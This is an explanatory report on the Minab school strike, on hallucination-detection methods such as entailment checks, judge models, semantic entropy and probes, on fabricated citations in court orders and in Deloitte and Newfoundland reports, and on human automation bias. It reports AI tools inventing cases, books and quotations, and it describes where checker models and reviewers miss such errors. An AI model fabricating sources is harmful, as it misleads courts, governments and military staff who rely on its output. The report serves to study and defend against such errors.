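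It isn't clear how strongly the 2019 note was worded, because the note itself remains secret. The senators' letter describes a remark that the site appeared to have changed from a naval facility into a school. In a later letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list after American intelligence had warned that it "should be removed". That wording would make the note a recommendation, which is harder to overlook than an observation.

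The targeting software had a separate safeguard, so the missing connection does not explain everything. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that built-in alerts had warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Staff could have acted on these alerts without seeing the analyst's note. Nobody has published how many other entries triggered the same alert, so it may have been too common to stand out. The senators argue that officials had weeks to plan the campaign, which makes lack of time a weak excuse for targets chosen in advance.

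Checking would not have required secret information. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Current satellite images could also have revealed the change, but only if somebody compared them with the old ones. Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a review. It is also unknown whether the agencies vetted the target.

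As in the Belgrade embassy bombing, someone had recorded the correct information years earlier, in a place that the people checking the target did not look. After that bombing, Tenet said that agencies cut database upkeep first when resources were tight. He promised faster updates and a rule requiring officials to report when a foreign embassy moves, but that rule would not have covered a school. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had raised the wider problem two months before the bombing, in a secret document that called for keeping databases ready for everyday military use instead of updating them in a crisis.

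### What is known about AI's part in the strike

The known failure in Minab is outdated data. No public evidence shows that a language model invented anything about the school. Investigators considered whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, but officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Former officials and others who spoke to Semafor blamed people. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of how the Pentagon tests AI, reach the same conclusion from the evidence so far.

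These officials may have reasons to protect a system the Pentagon depends on, but the dates support their account. The building already had the wrong label in 2019, years before the military was using language models for targeting, so the label can be explained without one.

The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller role for a language model. Central Command was using Claude with Maven that day, though the *Times* describes a narrower role for Claude than Kane and Chaudhry do, reporting that it helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. A model might have moved the Minab entry up a list or summarized its file. A summary that called the building a naval facility would have been faithful to the database and correctly cited, so it would have passed a test for fabrication.

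Some legal scholars think the question of who misidentified the school is too narrow. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions. Lawfare similarly argues that AI can turn bad data into bad results faster and on a larger scale. Speed can't explain why nobody corrected the database between 2019 and the war. It may be one reason staff ignored the alerts in February, but nobody has shown that it was.

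If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year and nobody updates the list for seven years, about 13 percent of the entries will be wrong. A force that attacked 20 of these targets in a day would hit two or three wrongly listed buildings, while one that attacked 1,000 would hit about 130. AI would not have caused any of these errors, but the force attacking 1,000 would have had much less time per target to find them.

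Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check could well have caught the Minab error, because the school was easy to find online.

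Such a check would also need access to the analysts' own notes, and it would have to treat old notes carefully. A search that halves a note's score for each year of its age would have cut the 2019 note's score by about 99 percent.

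## Automated detection of unsupported claims

Most software sold as hallucination detection looks for claims in a model's summary that the reports don't support. This is a narrower job than looking for mistakes in an agency's own data, as a program does when it compares a target list with Google Maps. Some detection methods compare the summary with the reports, while others ignore the reports and look for signs that the model was guessing.

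### Testing each claim against the reports

Entailment checking compares a summary with its source reports and labels each claim in the summary. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. An invented example of a summary sentence is "Dovan left the warehouse in autumn 2025 and now buys weapons for the Brigade from an office in Lenz (Report 2)."

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims that stand on their own, such as "Dovan left the warehouse in autumn 2025" and "Dovan buys weapons for the Brigade".
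2. Search software finds the passages most likely to bear on each claim.
3. An entailment model compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported, contradicted or neither.
4. The software flags every claim that isn't supported.

The weapons claim gets the label "neither" because Report 2 doesn't mention weapons. A checker that looked only for contradictions would pass this claim. It would also pass the mention of Colonel Brandt, since nothing in the reports contradicts the colonel's existence.

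Each step can fail. If the search misses the right passage, the software flags a supported claim. It may also flag a claim that combines two reports, because neither passage supports the claim alone. It usually misses merged identities, and it probably also misses when a summary drops "according to the source".

Entailment models are small and cheap to run, but they learn mostly from general text and may do badly on specialist material. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reviews of scientific papers and ran four ready-made checkers on them. On whole reviews, the checkers were right 51 or 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. On single sentences, the best of them, HHEM-2.1-Open, was right 64 percent of the time. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 67 percent, because only about a third of the sentences contained an error.

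Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a general model, using only prompting. It judged 58 percent of whole reviews and 80 percent of single sentences correctly. It did much better on single sentences even after allowing for the different mix of good and bad items, which is a good argument for splitting a summary into sentences before checking it.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the summary, the reports and a written definition of an error, and returns a verdict. It can assess a whole summary or a single claim. Unlike a small entailment model, it can read long documents and combine evidence from several passages.

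*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent comparison, tested six judges on 2,675 texts that older models had written from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked errors in 943 of the texts. Some of the judges were decision models, a new type of model that picks a verdict from a fixed list and attaches a probability instead of writing an explanation.

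| Judge | Bad texts missed | Good texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Jev (decision model) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad texts a judge flags and the share of good texts it passes. The three judges have equal balanced accuracy, but Perplexity's judge misses five times as many bad texts as GPT-6 Sol, so an agency choosing a judge needs both error rates. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per task and asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so other instructions might shift the balance between the two error rates.

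Texts with only one error were the hardest to catch. Perplexity's model caught 96 percent of texts with three or more marked errors but only 57 percent of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91 percent of the single-error texts. A target description whose only error is an invented name belongs in this harder group.

The judges' confidence is a weak guide to which verdicts need review. Across five types of error, GPT-6 Sol was at least 90 percent confident in 88 percent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its mistakes. Decision models were less overconfident. Passing the best decision model's least certain cases to another decision model raised balanced accuracy on this task to 84.6 percent, at a few percent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the best one alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

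### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. It needs the question and the model, but not the reports. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question. Another model grouped them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entailed the other. "Dovan works in Lenz" and "His office is in Lenz" would form one group. The score is

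SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the software can't see the model's token probabilities, it uses the share of answers in each group instead.

Suppose a model is asked ten times who Dovan's superior is. Five answers name Colonel Brandt, three name a Major Orlen, and two correctly state that no report names anyone. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and would reach its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is about 0.45 in this example.

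For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split the output into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers per question and compared them with the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a more direct version, which tests whether each of 25 new samples supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the claim. A weakness of this version is that if all 25 samples contradicted the claim, the entropy would be zero because the samples would agree with each other.

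In the 2024 tests, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 percent of the time. This probability is called the AUC, and chance would give 50 percent. A simpler entropy measure, which treats every wording as a different answer, reached 69 percent. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were from the Llama 2 generation. The researchers also withheld the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them, so the results are weak evidence about summaries of retrieved reports.

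The method can't detect an error that a model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the search misses Report 2, all ten answers may put Dovan at 14 Quay Street, in which case the entropy will be zero. The method can also give false alarms. In one case the samples all gave the same year, but some added the day and month, and the software treated the two forms as different in meaning.

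Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) instead uses the token probabilities from a single answer, and its method performs about as well as the sampling methods on eight sets of questions. This method would presumably miss the Quay Street error too, because a model given only Report 1 has no information that would make its output uncertain.

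### Probes for invented names

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing them. For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. A linear probe multiplies one such list, **h**, by learned weights, **w**, and turns the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity:

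p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens.

To train the probes, the researchers had models write long answers full of names and dates. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name and date and labelled it as supported or not. In a test with planted errors, this procedure caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

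On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine entities, the probe detected 72 percent of invented ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

An agency can probe only a model it runs itself, but that model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary. When the researchers fed one model's text through another model with a probe, the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. An open-weight model could therefore monitor summaries from a commercial one.

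A probe of this kind is much less useful when every name is genuine. In the sentence "Dovan's new office is on Mill Road in Lenz", the man, the street and the village are all real, but the combination is false. Obeso and colleagues list such false relations among the method's limits, along with statements that contradict a supplied document.

The probe was trained on labels that marked an entity as hallucinated if a web search could not confirm it. Marek Dovan, who appears only in secret reports, would have been marked as hallucinated. The probe might therefore flag correct names from intelligence reports but miss a summary that puts a famous general in the wrong place. This is a guess, because Obeso and colleagues tested general knowledge, medicine and mathematics, not summaries of private documents.

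### Looking up every cited report

Software can check whether a cited report exists without using a language model. It extracts every string in the summary that has the format of a report number, then looks for it in the holdings and in the record of reports retrieved for the model. A citation is suspicious if its number is missing from the holdings, and nearly as suspicious if the number is missing only from the record, because the report exists but the model never received it.

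To catch a claim that cites a real report but the wrong one, the software also has to run an entailment check against the cited report alone. A check against all the retrieved reports would pass the claim because another report supports it.

A lookup can fail even when the model didn't fabricate the citation. The analyst may have mistyped a genuine report number while editing, or the report may be in a compartment that the software can't search for this user. The larger gap is that the software can't check an invented sentence that has no citation. An agency could close this gap by flagging every uncited claim.

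### What a leaderboard score depends on

Public leaderboards use these detectors to rank models that write summaries. Vectara, a company that sells detection software, relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles. Its detector gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3 percent. The rate was 13.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, and above 10 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all four.

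The hallucination rate on a leaderboard such as Vectara's depends on the detector as well as the model. Suppose 3 percent of a model's summaries contain an error, and the detector finds 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the error-free summaries. The leaderboard would show a rate of about 7 percent, and about two-thirds of the flagged summaries would contain no error. Vectara's researchers cite the limits of existing detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) and introduce a judge that uses human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

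Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark averages the scores of several judges, according to The Decoder. This should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. But the benchmark is limited to tasks that need no expert knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model summarizes intercepts or cargo manifests.

### HemingwAI

The best-documented detection system for US defence use is a product of the contractor ASRC Federal. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes it as software that works with any language model and can run on a network with no outside connection. The software turns each answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, searches a reference database for each claim, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small language model then rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The user can click a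 highlighted claim in the answer to open the page that supports or contradicts it.

The developers tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers that people have marked as hallucinated or not. They report an 11 to 21 percent improvement in accuracy over Llama 3.2 working alone, but Llama 3.2 is a small open model from 2024 and a weak baseline in 2026. They used random runs of 100 questions, so an accuracy of 70 percent on one run would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. They don't give a false-alarm rate, so an agency can't estimate how many flags its analysts would have to check.

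The developers also ran a pilot with Army doctrine manuals, in which ASRC Federal's own military experts asked the questions. In a live demonstration, the model expanded the acronym PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". The experts found that a link to a manual several hundred pages long was of little use, so the developers added links to exact pages. These page links may be the most valuable feature, because they help readers even when HemingwAI's label is wrong.

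The pilot was easier than intelligence work because doctrine manuals are official, carefully edited and meant to be consistent with each other. The paper describes strong agreement between the software and the experts but gives no figures.

The "confidence score" could also mislead. In one example, the software verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8 percent, which is the share of claims that passed, not the probability that the answer is right. If one of the other four claims was a target's address, the answer could be useless, and so could an answer that scored 95 percent with the same kind of error.

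### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries of 18 claims each, and 1.5 percent of the claims are unsupported. Das and colleagues measured roughly these figures for their best system's answers about the GDPR. The summaries would then contain 270 unsupported claims and 17,730 supported ones.

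Suppose the checker flags 80 percent of the bad claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of the good ones (its specificity). It catches 216 bad claims and misses 54. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the good claims, or about 887, so only about one in five of its 1,103 flags is correct.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad claims caught | Bad claims missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
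|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 216 | 54 | 887 | 20% |
| 80% | 99% | 216 | 54 | 177 | 55% |
| 60% | 99% | 162 | 108 | 177 | 48% |

Raising specificity to 99 percent removes four-fifths of the false alarms, so more than half of the flags are correct. But developers often raise specificity by setting a higher threshold for flagging claims, which lowers sensitivity. In the last row, the checker misses twice as many unsupported claims.

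The first checker is still useful because only 0.3 percent of the claims it does not flag are bad, compared with 1.5 percent of all claims before the check. But the 54 bad claims it misses now look as though they have passed a test.

Lin and colleagues provide a real example with a similar error rate. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from a 2024 conference with the papers under review and found that 20 of them, or 1.7 percent, contained a hallucination. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B that the researchers had trained for the task flagged all 20 but also flagged 252 reviews that had none, so only 7 percent of its flags were right. On a test with planted errors in about half of the reviews, 87 percent of its flags had been right. The share fell mostly because real errors are much rarer. If the detector had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in that test, only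 about 10 percent of its flags would have been right.

Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, found 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms. Its specificity was 99.7 percent, far better than in the illustration, so detection can still work when errors are rare. But 20 errors are too few to estimate precisely how many such a model would miss. Results can also vary widely with the model, the prompt and the material: in the other study, GPT-6 Sol flagged 29 percent of good texts. An agency would have to measure the rates of missed errors and false alarms on its own reports, with errors about as rare as they are in practice.

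### Errors that agree with the reports

Even a perfect faithfulness checker will pass the lie about rockets in the Tarsk terminal and Dovan's 2021 address, because a report supports each of them. Lin and colleagues also found the reverse problem, when their detector flagged some reviewers for exaggerated claims that the reviewers had only quoted from the paper. Such a detector might likewise flag an accurate summary of an intercept in which the speaker boasts, yet miss a lie told in modest terms.

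Checking each claim in a summary doesn't reveal omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to test. Liu and colleagues told their judges to pass a text that only left out details. HemingwAI rates completeness, but no judge can notice that a report is missing if the search never found it. Software could also reverse the check by splitting the reports into claims and looking for each one in the summary, but this would flag nearly everything, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. The reverse check would work better with a short list of what a summary must contain, such as any civilians in the building and the date someone last observed it.

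A judge may also make the same mistake as the writer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) warns that when a search returns a wrong but confident passage, both models may accept it. The figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that even models from different companies share some errors. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's judge were both wrong on 4 percent of the texts, compared with about 1.3 percent if their errors had been independent. Annotators' mistakes, or texts that are hard for any reader, may explain some of the difference. Having the judge run its own search, instead of giving it the passages the writer used, is an easy way to remove one shared cause of error and gives the judge a chance of finding Report 2.

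## Fabricated references that passed institutional review

A person may catch a false reference that detection software misses, and most institutions assign someone to check documents before release. Courts and governments publish much of what they approve, so outsiders can sometimes see where that check failed. These public cases are the best available evidence on how false references get past reviewers, although checking public sources is easier than checking secret reports.

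### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began *AI Hallucination Cases*, the largest collection of these cases, in April 2025 because there was little data on the problem. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. Charlotin normally excludes cases based only on an accusation, but makes exceptions for some judges' own decisions. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

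Many of the people caught had no legal training. In October, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 that concerned people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Lawyers are the closer comparison for intelligence work because they have a professional duty to check what they sign. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

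The number of new cases per quarter may now be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he mainly credits better models and tools. Part of the fall probably reflects delays in adding cases to the database, which listed 1,455 on 17 May. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, it now holds about 1,630 cases decided by then, so roughly 175 were added later. The counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way. A falling count could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

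*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, shows why a reviewer should not rely on the writer for a copy of the source. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Senior professionals make these mistakes too. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian story quoted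 in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### Two federal orders that skipped review

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained fabrications. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain, and both replied in October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers found that it attributed to the defendants two quotations that the cited sources did not contain, credited other quotations to the wrong court decisions, and misreported the outcomes of real cases (Grassley, 2025). They wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the school.

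Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July. According to MeriTalk, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. After the defendants asked for a correction, a new order replaced it on 23 July. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the first order from public documents in the case.

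Both judges say that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that these early drafts reached the public docket without it. If they are right, the cases show that an unreviewed draft can look exactly like a finished order, but not whether the review would have caught the errors. A commander would have the same difficulty telling whether a target folder had been reviewed, unless the folder recorded which checks people had done.

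The citation software might have missed some of the errors anyway, because the opinion misreported the outcomes of some real decisions. Wingate's stricter new rules require a second law clerk to review every draft and staff to print and attach each cited case.

The correspondence itself contains citation errors. A footnote in Grassley's letter names Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case, and Wingate's letter gives two different years in the Mississippi case number. Nothing suggests that AI caused either error. People make such mistakes even in letters about wrong citations, so a wrong citation alone is weak evidence that a model wrote the text.

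### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the Australian case, officials checked the references before publication. The government had hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law. Most were broken links in footnotes, and three led to missing pages.

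A missing page can be a sign of an invented source or a typing error, and the official evidently assumed it was a typing error. Checking links could not have exposed the worst fabrications, because those were books and articles cited without links.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the fabricated references by reading Deloitte's report. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that one passage credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with a book that Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside Crawford's field.

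On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, in correspondence the department released separately. Crawford had confirmed that two books in the footnotes, cited on seven pages of the report, did not exist. The report also gave a false title for a real article by another academic, which, in the journalist's reading, argued against the position Deloitte used it to support. Five days later the journalist added to the list a quotation attributed to a federal judge. The court order that Deloitte cited contained neither the quotation nor the two numbered paragraphs it supposedly came from.

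Deloitte changed its explanation for the errors. In a draft statement of 22 August, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible for the review, objected that Deloitte had never given her department this explanation. She demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587, which Deloitte agreed to refund.

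The department also checked the footnotes itself, but this second check had weaknesses too. Reviewers could not find the source for about 20 entries in the final report. But they marked nearly all the unpublished interview records and documents as "accurate", noting in several cases that these were on file and not public. Nothing in the list shows that anyone opened them. Reviewers also passed two entries that cited the same article in different journals, which suggests that they stopped once they found a matching title. Their notes cover whether a source exists and whether its details are right, but rarely whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

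Deloitte proposed replacing several invented references with real works. In place of a nonexistent article on lessons from the social security system, it proposed a real one by the same author about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Finding a new source for an old claim is risky because the writer is looking only for support. Vaquill describes a related repair in which lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them. An Oregon federal court called it a cover-up.

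Deloitte maintains that the corrections changed none of its findings, which may well be true, since much of the work concerned computer code and business rules. But a finding that stays the same after its source is removed either rests on other evidence, which the report should cite, or has no support. On its page for the corrected version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

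### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two such cases in three months. On 28 August 2025 it released a ten-year education plan led by two professors (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). The plan had taken 18 months to write. Educators soon noticed that at least 15 of its sources were fabricated (Plagiarism Today, *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources*, 2025). One was a film that the National Film Board had supposedly made in 2008 (Price, *Newfoundland’s 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don’t Exist*, 2025).

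The education department later blamed AI but did not say who had used it. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the two professors said they could only assume the errors arose within government. If they are right, somebody added the false references after the named authors finished, and even a perfect check of the authors' draft would have missed them. The same could happen to a target folder, which several people edit as it grows.

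The second report was a 526-page plan for staffing the province's health service, for which Deloitte's Canadian firm charged nearly C$1.6 million. The health department published it in May 2025. Six months later, a local news site found at least four citations that were false or impossible to trace, as described in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*.

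The site's reporter, Justin Brake, contacted people whom the plan named as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, replied that her team had never done the cited cost-effectiveness study or had the financial data for it. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as a co-author of another study, had worked with only three of the six other people named. Another citation's link worked but led to an article on a different subject.

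Deloitte acknowledged that the citations were wrong but stood by its recommendations, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. In March 2026 the province overhauled how it awards contracts because of the two reports, as the summary of CBC News' *N.L. overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) explains.

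### Who found the errors

| Document | Time until someone raised the errors | Who raised them | What gave the errors away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neals's opinion | 22 days | Defendants' lawyers | Quotations missing from the cited sources |
| Wingate's order | 3 days at most | Defendants | People from outside the case |
| Deloitte's Australian report | 7 weeks from delivery | A welfare law researcher | A book outside its supposed author's field |
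| Education plan | About 2 weeks | Educators and journalists | Sources that did not exist |
| Health staffing plan | About 6 months | A reporter | Denials from the supposed authors |

Outsiders raised the errors in all five cases, and all of them had access to either the sources or the people who had supposedly written them. The defendants in the two court cases could open the sources, knew the subject and had a strong motive to check, but a finder does not need all three. Brake did not need to know health economics to ask MacLeod whether she had written a paper. Rudge had no obvious stake in the Australian report and became suspicious because of one odd title.

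When an insider deletes a false reference before release, it leaves no public case, so the five cases don't show that outsiders check better than insiders. Suppose 100 drafts contain an invented source. Internal reviewers catch 80 of them, and outsiders later notice 5 of the remaining 20. Outsiders would then have found all five public cases, although insiders caught 80 of the 85 drafts discovered. Officials inside the US military stopped the cargo-ship report, and the public knows about it only because people talked to CNN.

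The rate of false citations is also unknown, because nobody knows how many went unchallenged. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, which seems fair for the cases that courts have written about. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States because American court records are easier to obtain, so a country's total partly reflects how open its courts are. Totals also depend on what counts as a case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases by including suspected ones.

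### Who could find one in a target package

No opposing party reads a target package. The person it describes doesn't know it exists, and the legal adviser works for the attacking side and largely takes its facts as given. Journalists learn of the package, if at all, after the strike. An agency may employ someone with Rudge's kind of knowledge, like the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target, but that person has to come across the package in time and needs clearance for the reports it cites.

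The nearest equivalent to Brake's question to MacLeod is to ask the agency that supposedly issued the report. Vetting comes close, but an agency that looks only for its own reporting on Dovan could find nothing, abstain, and never notice that the package attributes a nonexistent report to it. Somebody would have to ask the agency whether it issued the cited report and whether that report names Dovan's superior.

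A nonexistent intelligence report is easier to identify than a nonexistent book. The Australian reviewers often wrote "unable to find" because a book can exist without appearing in any catalogue they searched. An intelligence agency numbers its own reports, so if its complete index, including restricted compartments, has no report with the cited number, the report does not exist. Looking up the number takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject.

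A similar lookup would have exposed Crawford's imaginary books, the National Film Board film and the two Canadian cost-effectiveness studies. It would not have flagged the court decisions that Neals's opinion misreported or the statute that Wingate's order misquoted, because those sources are real. Deloitte's footnotes gave the Australian court case the number of an unrelated migration dispute, so a search for that number would have found a real document from the wrong case.

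A reviewer has to open the source to catch those errors, and secrecy makes that harder. For many readers of a target package, the cited reports are on file but inaccessible, like the Australian interview records. Wingate's rule suggests attaching the cited paragraph of each report as a partial remedy. Software should copy the paragraph directly from the agency's holdings, because a copy supplied by the writer may itself be fabricated, as in *Mata*. If even the paragraph is too secret for the reader, someone with clearance would have to confirm that the citation matches the report and sign the confirmation.

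An agency could also estimate what share of its approved packages contain false references, which can't be calculated from the public cases. It could draw 200 approved packages at random and have cleared reviewers trace every citation. If the reviewers found no false references, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of its approved packages contained one that such a check would catch.

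## How often human reviewers notice fabrications

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers give people machine-written text or advice with known errors and count how many of the errors they correct. Most of these experiments involve doctors, and none appears to have tested intelligence analysts or targeting officers on summaries of reports. An agency could count the fabrications its reviewers missed by tracing every citation in a sample of approved packages, but it would not learn what share they had caught.

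### Doctors who sent the wrong draft

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. On average they failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

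In epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. For each error, 13 to 15 of them (65 to 75 percent) failed to deal with it properly, but only 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent without edits. So in roughly three cases in ten, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. An agency that treated edits as proof of checking would overestimate how well its staff check.

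The test was small, with twenty doctors and four errors. It was also a simulation, so the doctors may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. But most of them didn't think they were taking a risk, since 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's first choice of diagnosis was right 76.1 percent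 of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

The average understates how much the bad advice reduced accuracy, because the first group also received three good recommendations. If those doctors did as well as the others on those three cases, they were right on only about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice.

### Cognitive surrender

People often adopt a chatbot's wrong answer even when they are free to ignore it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments at the Wharton School, 1,372 people solved seven short reasoning puzzles, most of them with an optional chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

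In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8 percent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

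Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes the study as finding that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The confidence ratings instead suggest that most people didn't notice the AI was wrong, which is more worrying for anyone who depends on human review.

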